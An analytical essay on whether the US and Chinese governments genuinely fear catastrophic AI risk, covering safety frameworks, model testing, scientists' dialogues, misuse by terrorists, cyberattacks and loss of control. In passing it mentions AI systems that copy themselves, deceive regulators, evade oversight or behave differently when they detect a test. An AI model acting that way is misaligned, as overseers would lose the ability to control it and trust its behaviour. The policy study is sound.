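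Government testing of AI models is better evidence of concern than a signature, because the government has to pay for staff and equipment. CSET lists testing facilities among its examples of sunk costs. But the government can also use the tests to learn how good foreign models are, which would be useful even if it thought a catastrophe unlikely. The plan also did not require companies to pass a test before releasing a model.

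In 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for AI laws that covers children's safety, fraud, energy costs and copyright. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, the framework omits safety testing of frontier models and international coordination on the risks of developing them. Officials may have thought the existing tests were enough or wanted to avoid new duties for companies, but either way they passed up an obvious chance to ask for stronger safeguards.

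American officials have spoken most clearly about misuse by third parties. According to Clawdbytes (2026), a little-known website, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the Beijing summit in May 2026 that the two countries would discuss good safety practices and how to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors. He said the United States could have these discussions "because we are in the lead". By November he was also talking about keeping human judgment in command.

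Trump has dismissed fears about AI's threat to humanity as a "sick conspiracy", but has also said that AI's "bad elements" need careful management. He may have changed his mind, or he may think that AI is dangerous in some ways but that people who warn of extinction exaggerate. Chinese leaders have been more consistent in public, but they don't have to answer reporters' questions without preparation.

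### Do the two governments mean the same thing by "safety" and "control"?

The most systematic comparison of the two countries' concerns is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024, its researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and experts. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told people at home. The two sets of documents overlapped strongly on the need for reliable and transparent AI and at least moderately on every other major risk except privacy. The overlap was also "quite strong" on biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, though American documents discussed them more often.

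The study is useful but old. Its American documents came mostly from the Biden administration, and its Chinese documents predate all three versions of the safety framework. Thirteen of the Chinese documents also came from companies, which may have copied the vocabulary of their American competitors. An updated study would probably find more concern about catastrophe in Chinese documents and less in White House ones, although the Action Plan still contains some.

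A stronger objection is that the two governments use the same words for different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese officials often also apply it to political stability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that important parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For example, Chinese officials might consider a chatbot safe if it refuses to discuss a banned political subject, which US officials might see as censorship.

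The documents partly support this objection. One Chinese benchmark from 2024 listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", next to gambling and pornography. American officials were more interested in whether a model gave an attacker more help than the internet already did. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* also found that TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

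The two governments can want the same result without sharing a theory of safety. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, it matters little whether its developers classed the answer as illegal content or as a mass-casualty weapons risk. The benchmark's designers later renamed the "content security" category "bottom lines/red lines", which sounds closer to the American approach. Washington also mixes politics with testing. In the Action Plan, the White House asked the same center that studies weapons risks to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

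"Control" is just as ambiguous. In DigiChina's discussion of Xi's speech, Arcesati pointed out that Chinese officials have used "controllable" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought it was still unclear whether they shared Western safety researchers' fear of a capable system that pursues goals its makers never intended. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published a day before the speech, focused more on preserving human judgement and power in general.

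The party's interest in political control could make its fear of uncontrolled AI more believable. Sheehan and Singer observe that a system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. Few governments would be more alarmed by a powerful actor outside their control. Chinese leaders could therefore sincerely fear losing control of AI without sharing any of the liberal values that often accompany that concern in the West.

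### What the scientists' statements add

American, Chinese and other scientists have jointly endorsed much stronger positions on AI risk than their governments have. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects wording from the early meetings. In 2023 participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The following year they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They have also proposed red lines for AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators.

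The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, concentrated on misuse. The scientists warned that groups with little technical skill might within a year acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use, and asked governments to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Yao and Zhang took part.

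These statements show that Chinese and American experts can agree on a precise description of the danger, but they don't show what the governments think. People who already worry about AI are the most likely to attend such meetings, so the statements also can't show how common the worry is among scientists in either country.

China Media Project adds that the party's goals severely constrain what Chinese scientists can do. That is a good reason not to assume Yao is acting independently, but it also suggests that Beijing tolerates the warnings. Some of the same ideas have reached the leadership directly. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. In July, he warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The framework's drafters expressed a similar worry in 2026. It is hard to tell whether Zheng influenced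 them or was repeating a concern already spreading in Beijing.

The scientists' meetings and the document study are also not fully independent of each other. The Safe AI Forum co-hosts the meetings, and one of the study's two core contributors worked at the Forum. An organisation that promotes cooperation has a reason to look for common ground, though this doesn't make either source wrong.

### Do fears of catastrophe hide strategic aims?

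Each government has reasons to talk about safety even if it isn't worried. China wants other countries to see it as a responsible power and to buy its technology. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Chinese officials had treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem when China's models lagged behind American ones, and began to speak about it more seriously as the gap closed. She left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic".

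The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese models scored about 3% below American ones on benchmarks in October 2026, compared with about 15% earlier in the year. But this fits both explanations of China's new interest in safety, because a country with stronger models has more customers to reassure and also more to fear from its own systems.

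American officials could have strategic motives too. Warnings about dangerous AI help justify keeping chips from China, and Xi criticised that sort of policy in Shanghai when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". *Red Lines* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats Chinese AI itself as a serious and growing threat to US national security. A Chinese official who reads it could reasonably suspect that Americans worry more about China than about AI.

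A fear can be useful to a government and still be genuine. Washington, for example, had strategic reasons to worry about Soviet missiles, which were real. Speeches alone can't show whether a fear is genuine, because a sincere leader and a calculating one would give nearly the same speech. Spending and rules are better evidence, and they suggest that both the US and Chinese governments are moderately worried. Each pays for or supports tests for dangerous capabilities, but neither is known to have slowed its leading companies because of the results.

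Critics also point out that both governments are still racing. Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced American chips, and Beijing is trying to spread AI through the whole Chinese economy. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks "in both rhetoric and practice", and the same is true of the Trump administration.

Yet racing is weaker evidence against fear than it seems, because a government may race out of fear of what a rival would do with the technology. Suppose 80% of worried governments would race, and 95% of unworried ones would. An observer who thought a government was 50% likely to be worried would lower that estimate only to 46% after seeing it race. Racing does show that neither government fears AI enough to let the other get ahead.

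The lack of practical cooperation is similarly ambiguous evidence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsements produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow up. Two presidents who both feared catastrophe could therefore achieve very little together if their officials lacked the staff or authority to do this work.

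### Which fears the two governments share

The evidence is much better for some dangers than for others.

| Danger | Evidence from China | Evidence from the United States | Is the fear shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals making biological or chemical weapons | Safety framework since 2025; official benchmark | Action Plan; model testing; Bessent's remarks in May | Probably |
| AI-driven cyberattacks | 2026 framework; tests of coding models | Action Plan; model testing | Probably for criminals; less clearly for states |
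| People losing control of AI | 2026 framework; Xi's speech; official benchmark | Research on control in the Action Plan; Bessent's remarks in November | Unclear |

Misuse by third parties is the best candidate for a shared fear. Neither government gains if a terrorist group makes a virus, and the two can discuss the danger without accusing each other. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, discussed it with Brookings in Munich in February 2026 and then published a report on how terrorists and criminal groups could misuse AI. One chapter is about whether China and the United States could limit the problem together, and another is partly about how their perceptions of it differ.

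American and Chinese officials may still disagree about the remedy. Once a Chinese company publishes an open model, it can't take it back from a criminal who has downloaded it. An American official might therefore want China to keep its best models closed, and a Chinese official might see this as a request to give up an advantage.

Cyberattacks are a more awkward subject because both countries' intelligence services carry them out. Chinese and American officials can agree that a gang should not be able to shut down a hospital with an AI agent, but they are much less likely to agree on limits to their own hackers' use of AI agents. *Promising Topics* found that American documents, unlike Chinese ones, showed particular concern about helping an adversary's cyber forces.

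The two governments have partly swapped public positions on loss of control. In 2024, American documents gave much more attention than Chinese ones to models that copy themselves or evade oversight. By late 2026, Xi and a Chinese standards committee had both warned about losing control of AI, while the most prominent American statements were Trump's dismissal of such fears and Bessent's brief support for human judgement. American officials may worry more than they say in public, since their government has access to the companies with the strongest models.

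American and Chinese specialists could still work on the problem without agreeing on how likely it is. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to measure loss-of-control risks, test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and build secure environments that can contain them. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thought it was too early for arms control because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the necessary data. China Daily reports that he favoured discussing standards, principles and guidelines first. Those would also commit neither government to much, but if either later made its own companies follow them, its fear would be easier to believe.
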